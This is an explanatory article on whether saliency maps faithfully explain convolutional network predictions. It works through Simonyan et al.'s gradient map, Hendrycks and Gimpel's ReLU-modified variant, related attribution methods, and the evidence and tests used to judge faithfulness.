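# Do saliency maps faithfully explain a convolutional network's predictions? The gradient map, Hendrycks and Gimpel's variant, and the evidence

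## What a saliency map is, and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map is a picture that marks the pixels on which an image classifier's prediction supposedly depends. It has the same height and width as the image and gives each pixel one score, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient map, the standard version for convolutional networks. Three years later, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a more colourful variant. These maps are now common in medical imaging, where a doctor may want to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Researchers have argued for most of the maps' history about whether they show what the network used.

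"Saliency" has another use in computer vision. "Saliency prediction" means forecasting where people will look in a picture, and *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) examines networks built for that task. The saliency maps discussed here concern a classifier instead.

### How a convolutional classifier reaches a prediction

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The resulting grid, called a feature map, has high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero. Max-pooling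 shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier layers, so their filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training on labelled examples sets all the weights.

Simonyan and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256. Fully connected layers followed, in which each unit receives every value from the previous layer. The last of these produced 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

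A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If a network with only three classes gives an image logits of 5 for "boat", 3 for "aeroplane" and 1 for "horse", the softmax gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues used the class's logit instead, which doesn't depend on the other logits in this way.

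### The gradient and the backward pass

If we raise one pixel value slightly and run the network again, we can divide the change in a logit by the change in the pixel value. As the change in the pixel value shrinks, this ratio approaches the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel value. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for every number in the image. A large positive derivative means that brightening the pixel slightly in that colour would raise the logit steeply, and a large negative derivative means that it would lower the logit steeply.

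Nudging pixels one at a time is slow. As Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out, it takes one run of the network per pixel value plus one for the original image. For a colour image 227 pixels square, that is 154,588 runs. The backward pass gets the exact gradient from a single run forward and a single pass back. It starts at the chosen logit with the value 1 and carries a signal towards the input, layer by layer, with one rule for each kind of layer:

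- At a convolutional layer, it convolves the signal with the same filters, flipped.
- At a ReLU, the signal passes wherever the ReLU's input was positive during the forward run, and becomes zero elsewhere.
- At a max-pooling layer, the signal goes only to the position that held the largest value.

A toy network with two pixels, whose values are 2 and 1, illustrates the ReLU rule. One hidden unit computes the first pixel minus the second, which is 1, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The other computes the second minus the first, which is −1, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The logit is three times the first unit plus four times the second, so it equals 3. In the backward pass, the first unit receives a signal of 3 and the second a signal of 4. The second unit's ReLU was off, so its 4 becomes zero. Only the 3 reaches the pixels, and the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −3 for the second.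 Hendrycks and Gimpel's variant changes this ReLU step, so its output is no longer the true gradient.

### Three questions a map might answer

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field still has no consensus on what saliency maps are for. Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: which pixels would change the score if altered slightly (sensitivity), how much each pixel added to the score the image actually received (contribution), and which features the network relies on across many images (reliance).

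The gradient measures sensitivity by definition, but it can be a badly wrong measure of contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments. A saver's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is therefore 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, whatever the saver has put in, and it correctly shows that the next dollar would earn more in the second. But if the saver has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, so the investment with the smaller gradient contributes more. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, notes that the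 units differ too, since sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and contribution is in units of output.

Contribution is also difficult to define because it has to be measured against a baseline. In the investment example, the baseline is investing nothing. For an image, it is usually a black picture, so a black pixel contributes zero whatever the network does with it. Mucsányi and colleagues object that the black pixels of a black camera very likely do help a network recognise the camera.

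Sensitivity and contribution can differ in real networks too. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, trained convolutional networks to play the Atari game Breakout and measured the size of the gradient at each pixel. The gradient was largest around the ball and smaller on the ball itself. This makes sense as a measure of sensitivity, because a ball in those places would most change the network's estimate of its future score. A viewer who took the map as a measure of contribution would think that the empty space mattered more than the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that gradients describe how the output varies locally and do not, strictly speaking, explain the prediction. They favour a method that divides the output itself among the pixels, which produced maps centred on the ball. *Toward Understanding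 the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about plain gradients, based on a regression test in which they gave almost the same score to every linear effect and failed to recover how much each input had added to a particular prediction.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can do both jobs in general. The core of the argument is that a linear function of D pixels takes D + 1 numbers to describe, D weights and a constant, while a saliency map has only D numbers.

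Reliance is harder to read off a map because each map belongs to one image. A pixel in the top left corner may be sky in one photograph and a mast in the next, and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) gives this as the reason many methods explain a single prediction at a time. Averaging the maps does not help much, since Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network might recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow, while the average of all the ship maps only marks the centre of the picture.

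By sorting the maps into clusters, the researchers found that one convolutional network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the image's edges, which was mostly plain blue for this class. They had missed this when they looked through the maps by eye. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly, which is better evidence than the maps alone that the network relied on the padding.

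### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network used to make its prediction. It differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the map looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularize this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They wrote about language models, but their definitions don't depend on language. They warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the program reached it.

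*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for images, requiring an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A map can look convincing and still fail this standard. In the paper's example, a heatmap highlights a lesion in a breast scan, yet altering the lesion hardly changes the prediction.

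A third property, localisation, is how well a map's high scores overlap the object or lesion that people have marked. It is the easiest of the three to measure, but networks don't always recognise an object by the object itself, so it is not a reliable substitute for faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues expected high-gradient pixels to correspond to the object's location, and used their maps to find objects.

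But a classifier may recognise boats by the water around them. A faithful map of its predictions would then highlight the water and miss the boat, so it would score badly on localisation. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a classifier, a Fisher vector model, which is an older technique that feeds statistics about small image patches to a linear classifier. It detected boats mainly by water in the lower half of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as "aeroplane". The convolutional network they compared it with relied on the boat's outline and still found evidence of a boat in the wreck. This difference would have been hard to infer from accuracy, since the Fisher vector model's average precision on boats was 71% and the network's was 77%.

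Convolutional networks can have the same problem. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) studied a network trained only on whole-image labels. Its maps did not separate boats from water or trains from tracks. They grouped the image regions that the maps marked, asked a person which groups were background, and suppressed those. The share of speedboats that the maps located correctly rose from 42% to 80%. They did not retrain the network, so it still used the same evidence to recognise speedboats. If water was part of that evidence, the edited maps were less faithful, even though they located the boats better.

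The same problem is less obvious in medical images. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, found that maps of brain scans concentrated far better on meningiomas than on gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour were of similar size. Gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them. The classifier may have used that surrounding tissue, which lies outside the area marked as tumour. If so, a faithful map would highlight the tissue and get a lower localisation score as a result. This is a conjecture, and the localisation scores alone cannot confirm or rule it out.

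Whether a map is faithful also depends on the question it is meant to answer. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the gradient measures exactly how the score responds to infinitesimal changes in single pixels, but does not necessarily identify the causes of the prediction. Some disputes over whether a map is "faithful" are about which of these two things it should show.

### Why faithfulness is hard to check

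People want a saliency map because the reasons for a network's prediction lie in millions of weights and the arithmetic of the forward pass, where nobody can read them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human labels don't solve this problem, because they record where the object is and not what the network used.

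Looking at a map does not settle whether it is faithful either. When a map marks something odd, the method may have failed, or the network may actually rely on something odd. Mucsányi and colleagues note that no single visual inspection can tell these cases apart. Ancona and colleagues add that viewers tend to favour the map that matches their own expectations, which penalises a method that correctly shows a network relying on something unexpected.

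An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so there is always some input on which it misleads. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, and for which networks and images.

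Researchers usually have no known correct map to compare against, so they rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. They can prove from a method's formula what its maps can and cannot depend on. In randomisation tests, they scramble the network's weights or training labels and check whether the maps change. In deletion tests, they remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure the effect on the prediction. In known-feature tests, they use a network whose decisive features they have fixed in advance, which lets them check the map directly, but only in an artificial setting. They also test whether maps reflect the changes in adversarial images, which are images deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. User and clinical studies measure whether people who see the maps make better judgements, which is evidence of usefulness and only indirectly of faithfulness.

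## Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's gradient map

### From a linear score to a derivative

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a classifier much simpler than a convolutional network. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the constant. They argue that the size of a weight in this model gives the importance of its pixel, whatever the weight's sign.

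A convolutional network's logit is not a weighted sum of pixels, so it has no such weights. Close to a particular image I₀, however, a weighted sum can approximate it. The first-order Taylor expansion finds the one that matches both the logit's value and its slope at I₀:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights are now the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixel values, evaluated at I₀. A single backward pass computes them, and they differ from image to image.

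The last step turns the derivatives into a picture. In a greyscale image, each pixel's score is the absolute value of its derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and its score is the largest of their absolute values:

M(i, j) = max over channels k of |w(i, j, k)|

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 therefore gets a score of 0.9. Later authors vary this step. For instance, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) add up the scores of the three channels in *Not Just A Black Box*.

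The derivation is mathematically sound, but it makes the disputable assumption that a weight alone measures importance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models usually inspect each weight multiplied by its feature's value. That product measures how much the feature contributes to the output, whereas the weight alone measures how sensitive the output is to the feature.

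Simonyan and colleagues also describe the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which follows from the map's definition. They expected these pixels to mark the object's location, but that does not follow from the Taylor expansion.

### A network with two pixels

A network with two input pixels, three ReLU units and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. For the image x = (1, 2), the units have weights (3, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 0) and output 5, 1 and 1, so all three are on. The score for class A is the sum of these outputs weighted by 0.1, 2 and −1, and the score for class B uses the weights 2, 0.1 and −1.

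The logit of class A is 0.1 × 5 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.5. Because every ReLU is on, the backward pass lets every signal through, and the gradient is the same combination of the units' weights, 0.1 × (3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) = (−2.7, 2.1). Class B's logit and gradient are computed the same way.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Gradient | (−2.7, 2.1) | (4.9, 2.1) |
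| Gradient map | (2.7, 2.1) | (4.9, 2.1) |

The linear approximation for class A is −2.7 times the first pixel plus 2.1 times the second. It is exact as long as all three units stay on. Raising the first pixel from 1 to 3 switches off the second unit, so the approximation gives a logit of −3.9 while the network gives −1.9. The gradient map describes the network only near the given image, and in a deep network with many ReLUs that region can be very small.

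Both maps rank the first pixel above the second, but the absolute value hides that the first pixel affects the two classes in opposite directions. Raising it by 0.1 lowers class A's logit by 0.27 and raises class B's by 0.49. A viewer who saw only the maps might conclude that both classes rely mainly on this pixel. The second pixel scores 2.1 in both maps, although raising it slightly raises both logits equally and so leaves the gap between them unchanged.

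Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the signs of the derivatives depends on the images. In a standard set of handwritten digits the strokes are always white, so a positive derivative marks a place where ink supports the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball, so a negative derivative is not necessarily evidence against the class. On ImageNet they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, draw the maps once with absolute values and once with different colours for positive and negative scores.

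The idea of explaining a single prediction by its gradient predates 2013. Simonyan and colleagues credit *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), a preprint later published as a journal article in 2010. Its "explanation vector" contains the derivatives of a class's probability, not its logit, with respect to each input feature, with their signs kept.

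In one experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten 2s from 8s. The explanation vector for a 2 showed which strokes to add, and sometimes which to erase, to turn it into an 8. Because a support vector machine does not output probabilities, they fitted a second classifier to imitate it and differentiated that one. The two classifiers disagreed on only 2% of the test digits, but the explanations strictly describe the second one.

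They also trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and ranked 142 features, mostly counts of molecular substructures, by their average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top. The five known to counteract them came near the bottom, with an average rank of 138. Taking absolute values first would probably have mixed the two groups. The agreement with chemistry is reassuring about the model, but it shows only that the explanation is plausible, since an explanation could match the textbooks while the model did something else.

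### The network, the ten crops and the class images

Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet recognition challenge ILSVRC-2013. On the validation images, the network's top guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its top five guesses missed the correct class 17.7% of the time. These error rates were good for a single network at the time, and slightly better than the 40.7% and 18.2% of the network that inspired its design.

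The paper's example maps explain the network's top prediction on randomly chosen test images. At this error rate, roughly four in ten such maps would explain a wrong prediction. That is legitimate for a tool meant to show what the network did, but a map can miss the labelled object because the network predicted a different one.

Each map that Simonyan and colleagues published is also an average of ten maps, one for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. It was common at the time to classify an image by running the network on ten such versions. The averaged map probably looks smoother than the map from a single backward pass, which most later comparisons use.

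The paper contains a second technique that is easy to confuse with the saliency map, because it uses the same derivatives. Instead of explaining a given image, it creates a new one that gets as high a score as possible for a class:

maximise S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term penalises large pixel values, and λ sets how heavily. The procedure starts from an image of zeros and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the result, while the network's weights stay fixed. At the end, the researchers add the average training image. The class images look dreamlike, with several views of the object in one picture. They show what the network has learned about a class in general and don't depend on any particular photograph, so they cannot explain an individual prediction.

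Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits to produce these class images, reasoning that a class's probability can rise merely because other logits fall. When they tried maximising the probability instead, the images were less distinct. They also used the logit for the saliency maps, but the same argument applies less directly there because a prediction is a choice between classes, and a single logit leaves out the other classes' scores.

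### What the localisation test measured

The paper's only quantitative support for its maps comes from the challenge's localisation task. For each image, an entrant made five guesses at the object's class and drew a box around the object for each guess. Under the scoring rule in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), an answer was correct if one of the guesses named the right class and the area shared by that guess's box and a human-drawn box was more than half the area the two boxes covered together.

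Simonyan and colleagues turned each map into a box in several steps:

1. They took the pixels in the top 5% of saliency (above the 95% quantile) as a sample of the object's colours.
2. They took the pixels in the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's colours.
3. An existing algorithm called GraphCut used the two samples to label every pixel as object or background.
4. They kept the largest connected piece of object and drew the tightest box around it.

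They repeated this for each of the five guesses. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, a network from New York University called OverFeat. Russakovsky and colleagues list only these two localisation entries for that year. The winner had an advantage because it had trained on boxes, whereas the gradient map needed only image labels. The team's own entry from the previous year, an older kind of system that did train on boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

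This is an impressive result for a method that nobody had trained to find objects, but it is weak evidence about whether the maps were faithful. Some of the error comes from classification, because an image counts as a failure whenever the right class is missing from the five guesses. GraphCut also accounts for part of the success. Simonyan and colleagues used it because a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, and GraphCut could spread the marking to the rest of the dog by colour. The box therefore depends heavily on colours that the network may have ignored.

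The human-drawn boxes are also the wrong standard for faithfulness, as the example of boats and water showed. Russakovsky and colleagues say the organisers introduced the task to test whether algorithms had learned the object rather than its surroundings. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, their own method marked pixels on the leaf as well as on a cabbage butterfly. Scoring against a box around the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors.

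Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, scored a rectangle in the middle of the image, covering half its area and identical for every photograph. It failed on 46.3% of ImageNet validation images, while the gradient map failed on 41.7%. Two published saliency methods did worse than the rectangle. The rectangle can locate many objects without using any information from the network because many ImageNet photographs have a large object in the centre. These figures are not comparable with those of the 2013 challenge, since every method here received the correct label in advance. The gradient map's lead of 4.6 points suggests that it carries some information about where the object is.

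Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between localisation and faithfulness in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained two versions of a network to classify brain tumours, one with an extra training objective that made its maps move consistently when the scan was flipped or cropped. With this objective, the share of scans in which the map's highest point lay inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, but there was no consistent gain or loss in faithfulness. The ordinary network did better on a deletion test, the other did better on a test that restored pixels in order of saliency, and the two tied on a third measure. The study used one dataset and one kind of map, and its differences in faithfulness were about as large as the variation between groups of patients.

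### Four later methods

Researchers soon proposed alternatives to the plain gradient, and most tests of faithfulness compare several of them. In the formulas below, S is the logit and x is the image.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues explain the product as a first-order estimate of how much a pixel adds to the score compared with setting it to zero. In the two-pixel network, the product for class A is (−2.7, 4.2), so the second pixel now ranks first. The two numbers add up to the logit of 1.5 because this network has no constant terms. Setting the first pixel to zero raises the logit by 2.7, as estimated, but setting the second to zero lowers it by only 2.2, not 4.2, because one of the ReLUs switches off before the pixel reaches zero.

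The multiplication makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the gradient at the image with its average along a straight path from a baseline x′, usually a black image:

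(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The average also picks up features whose local derivative has fallen to zero because the score has levelled off (saturation).

The scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the two-pixel network gives the same scores as gradient times input, because dimming the whole image never switches a unit off. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, the second unit is off for the first two-thirds of the path, and the scores for class A become about (1.37, 1.53). The first pixel now counts for class A instead of against it, because it is darker than its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that average gradients along a path, only the straight path always treats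 interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still rests on assumptions despite such proofs, because the proofs fix the class of permitted methods in advance.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) × Σ ∂S/∂x at x + noise

Smilkov and colleagues recommend random noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. They wanted to reduce the speckle in plain gradient maps. When they changed an image by an amount too small to see, the derivatives at one pixel changed sharply, although the network still classified every version correctly. This supports the view that the speckle is meaningless local variation, but they concede that the scattered pixels might actually matter to the network. Smoother maps cannot show which explanation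 is right, and they judged theirs by eye. In the two-pixel network, this much noise would leave the map almost unchanged because no ReLU is near its switching point.

**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute one weight for each feature map Aₖ in that layer by averaging the logit's derivatives over all Z positions in the map. They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

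aₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )

The result is coarse, only 14 by 14 for the networks they used, and has to be enlarged to cover the image. Grad-CAM discards negative values, on the grounds that they probably belong to other classes, whereas the gradient map makes them positive. In another test of localisation, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet with the same network, and Grad-CAM had an error of 46.4% against 51.5% for the gradient map. To recover fine detail, they multiply the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, which uses a modified backward rule, and call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

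## Hendrycks and Gimpel's map

Guided backpropagation, which Selvaraju and colleagues combined with Grad-CAM, is an ordinary backward pass with a different rule at each ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) use another rule there in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. In both methods, convolutional and max-pooling layers pass the signal back exactly as they do for the gradient map. The methods therefore differ only in a short calculation at each ReLU, which a deep network repeats many times.

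### Earlier changes to the ReLU rule

The earliest of these changes comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to see what the units in the middle of a network respond to. Their "deconvolutional network" starts from the activation of one unit, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by repeating three operations:

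1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that held the maximum during the forward run.
2. Rectifying replaces negative values with zero.
3. Filtering convolves the result with the layer's own filters, flipped.

The first and third operations match the ordinary backward pass, but the second does not. At a ReLU, the true gradient depends on whether the unit was on during the forward pass, whereas the deconvolutional network uses only the sign of the backward signal. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps never contain negative values after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't either.

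One feature map in the fifth layer responded strongly to a set of photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. They checked the method by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the feature map's activity, which dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the reconstruction had marked. This is direct evidence that the reconstruction found what activated the feature map, although they show it for only three photographs.

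The same check shows why such a picture does not explain a prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had difficulty using the deconvolutional network on a classifier they had built without max-pooling. The classifier had 12 convolutional layers, and its top guess was wrong for 41.2% of ImageNet validation images, about the same error rate as the best-known network of 2012. Without max-pooling, there are no recorded positions for the unpooling step, so the reconstruction no longer depends on the photograph. This worked for the first three layers but produced no recognisable structure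 for higher layers, probably because those units respond to many different patterns and no single picture represents them.

Guided backpropagation combines both conditions. It passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. The first condition makes the map depend on the input image, and the second removes signals from units that would lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither this method nor the deconvolutional network computes a true gradient.

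To compare the methods fairly, they added max-pooling to their trained network, which gave the deconvolutional network the positions it needed. They also compared the methods on a network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures both times. They judged this by eye and wanted to show what a unit had learned to detect, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the pictures explain a classification.

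### Replacing the signal with 1

Hendrycks and Gimpel kept both conditions of guided backpropagation but discarded the size of the signal. Their rule passes back 1 wherever the unit was on and the signal is positive, and 0 everywhere else.

In the table below, x is the value that entered the ReLU during the forward pass, and R is the signal arriving from the layer above. Each of the last three columns shows what the rules pass back in one case.

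| Rule | Passes back (otherwise 0) | x = 4, R = 0.3 | x = 4, R = −0.5 | x = −2, R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | R, if x > 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R, if R > 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | R, if x > 0 and R > 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hendrycks-Gimpel map | 1, if x > 0 and R > 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proves that the guided rule's two conditions both hold exactly when the unit's output multiplied by its signal is positive. This product is the hidden-layer equivalent of gradient times input, a rough estimate of how much the unit adds to the score. Guided backpropagation keeps the units for which the estimate is positive, and their signals still carry information about how much each one matters. The Hendrycks-Gimpel rule instead counts a unit that barely supports the class as much as one that decides it.

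As the signal travels down the network, each convolutional layer multiplies the incoming zeros and ones by its weights and adds up the results. This gives a range of positive and negative numbers, which the next ReLU turns back into zeros and ones. VGG-16, the network that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Every layer except the last has a ReLU, so ReLUs turn the signal into zeros and ones 15 times.

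The map's numbers therefore no longer reflect the size of the logit. Multiplying all the weights of VGG-16's last layer by 100 would make every logit 100 times as sensitive to every pixel. The gradient map would grow by the same factor, but the Hendrycks-Gimpel map would not change.

Another consequence is that every signal entering the final step, from the first ReLU to the pixels, is 0 or 1. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each three pixels square, and the finished map is the sum of these filters at all the positions where a 1 arrives. Deeper layers determine which filters appear and where, but not how strongly. This probably explains much of the map's appearance. A faint signal from a patch of empty sky adds as much colour as a strong signal from an animal's eye, so areas that guided backpropagation leaves nearly blank fill up with detail.

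### The version for GELU networks

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also proposed the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth alternative to the ReLU, in 2016. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its output is almost the same as a ReLU's for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but it has no sharp corner in between.

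A footnote in their paper extends the map to such networks. If g is the GELU and g′ its derivative, the rule passes back

g′(x) × g′(R)

The ReLU rule has the same form, because the derivative of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Both versions evaluate the activation function's derivative twice, once at the forward value, as the chain rule requires, and once at the backward signal, which has no basis in calculus.

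The smooth version gives very small signals a factor of about 0.5, whatever their sign. The GELU's derivative is 0.5 at zero, rises to about 1.08 at an input of 1, and is slightly negative at −1, so a signal of 0.001 gives 0.501 and a signal of −0.001 gives 0.499. A copy of Hendrycks and Gimpel's code on the notebook-hosting site notebook.community has a commented-out line that avoids this by dividing the signal by 0.01 before applying the curve, which makes the step much steeper. A signal of 0.02 then gives about 0.98. The footnote leaves out this division. According to the footnote, the GELU maps look similar to the others, but the paper prints none of them.

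### How the map ended up in a paper about adversarial images

Hendrycks and Gimpel's map first appeared in August 2016, in a paper titled *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*. By the final version of March 2017, for the workshop track of the machine learning conference ICLR, the title no longer mentioned the map, which had moved to an appendix. Both titles mention adversarial images, so it is understandable that people sometimes mistake the map for a tool for explaining or detecting them.

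Hendrycks and Gimpel introduce the map in the appendix with the words "Let us now stop considering adversarial images", then turn to what they call a different goal of AI safety, making neural networks easier to interpret. They applied the map to photographs that nobody had altered to fool the network. VGG-16 misclassified three of the four photographs in the final version anyway, which may have added to the confusion.

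The rest of the paper offers three ways to detect adversarial images. The first measures unusual variation in an image along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. The second uses the network's softmax probabilities, and the third measures how badly a second network reconstructs the image. On small ImageNet pictures, the first method ranked an adversarial image above an ordinary one every time for one kind of attack and 92.4% of the time for another. Other researchers later defeated these detectors.

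### Four photographs and no measurement

The only evidence for the map in the paper's final version is one figure. It shows four photographs in the top row, the new maps in the middle row and guided backpropagation in the bottom row. VGG-16 classified the photographs as a lakeside, a water snake, a goldfish and a seashore. The code starts the backward pass from the largest logit, so each map is supposed to explain the class that the network chose, whether or not that class is correct.

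Some of the colour comes from how the maps are drawn. The gradient map has only one score per pixel, so it is greyscale. Hendrycks and Gimpel draw the positive values of all three channels as a colour image, after dividing by the map's largest value. A region looks blue if its scores in the blue channel are high. They draw guided backpropagation the same way, so that comparison is fair in this respect. A coloured gradient map is just as easy to make, but the figure doesn't include one.

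The network classifies a photograph of a desert as a lakeside. Hendrycks and Gimpel say the map shows that bluer clouds or a more orange sunlit sky would raise the logits. They infer that the network treated the clouds as a lake and the sky as its shore. The network also classifies a fish as a water snake. In that map, the background resembles water and the scales look greener and more sharply defined, like a snake's. In the goldfish's map, some white patches turn orange, while guided backpropagation mostly shows the eye. For the last photograph, they conclude that a blue sky above a darker lower region led the network to predict a seashore.

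These are reasonable guesses about what the network did, and the one about the clouds would explain an otherwise baffling error. But the map shows only blue in one place and orange in another, and it takes a person who already knows that the answer was "lakeside" to interpret the colors as water and shore. The first version of the paper included the caveat that the results are "open to various interpretations", but the final version's account of the map does not.

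The captions in the September 2016 notebook show how freely one can interpret these pictures. VGG-16 classified a picture of Azula, a cartoon character who throws blue flames, as a sea slug, and one caption attributes this to the network mistaking the flames for water. Another uses the map's negative values to argue that making a lakeshore bluer would change its classification as a lakeshore. A third claims that bluer clouds in a desert would support the same kind of class. The lakeshore and desert captions could both be right, since a network may treat blue differently in different places, but the pictures alone cannot confirm either.

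The blue in the clouds may also have a more mundane explanation. Gu and Tresp (2019) note in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* that earlier work found that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. If the Hendrycks-Gimpel map does the same, some of its colours and textures may come from the photograph and the first-layer filters, and would look much the same whatever class the network chose.

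The figure supports the modest claim that the new maps contain more visible detail than those from guided backpropagation. The extra detail could be evidence that guided backpropagation misses, or the map could be giving equal prominence to signals that hardly affect the prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored their detectors with standard measures of accuracy on up to three datasets, but they report no score for the map.

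### Whether the map shows which colours would raise the logit

The claim about bluer clouds is more specific than the claim about detail and is easy to check. If a positive score for a pixel's blue channel means that more blue would raise the logit, the score must have the same sign as the true derivative, at least for small changes. The paper does not test this, but the two-pixel network used earlier to illustrate the gradient map is small enough to check by hand.

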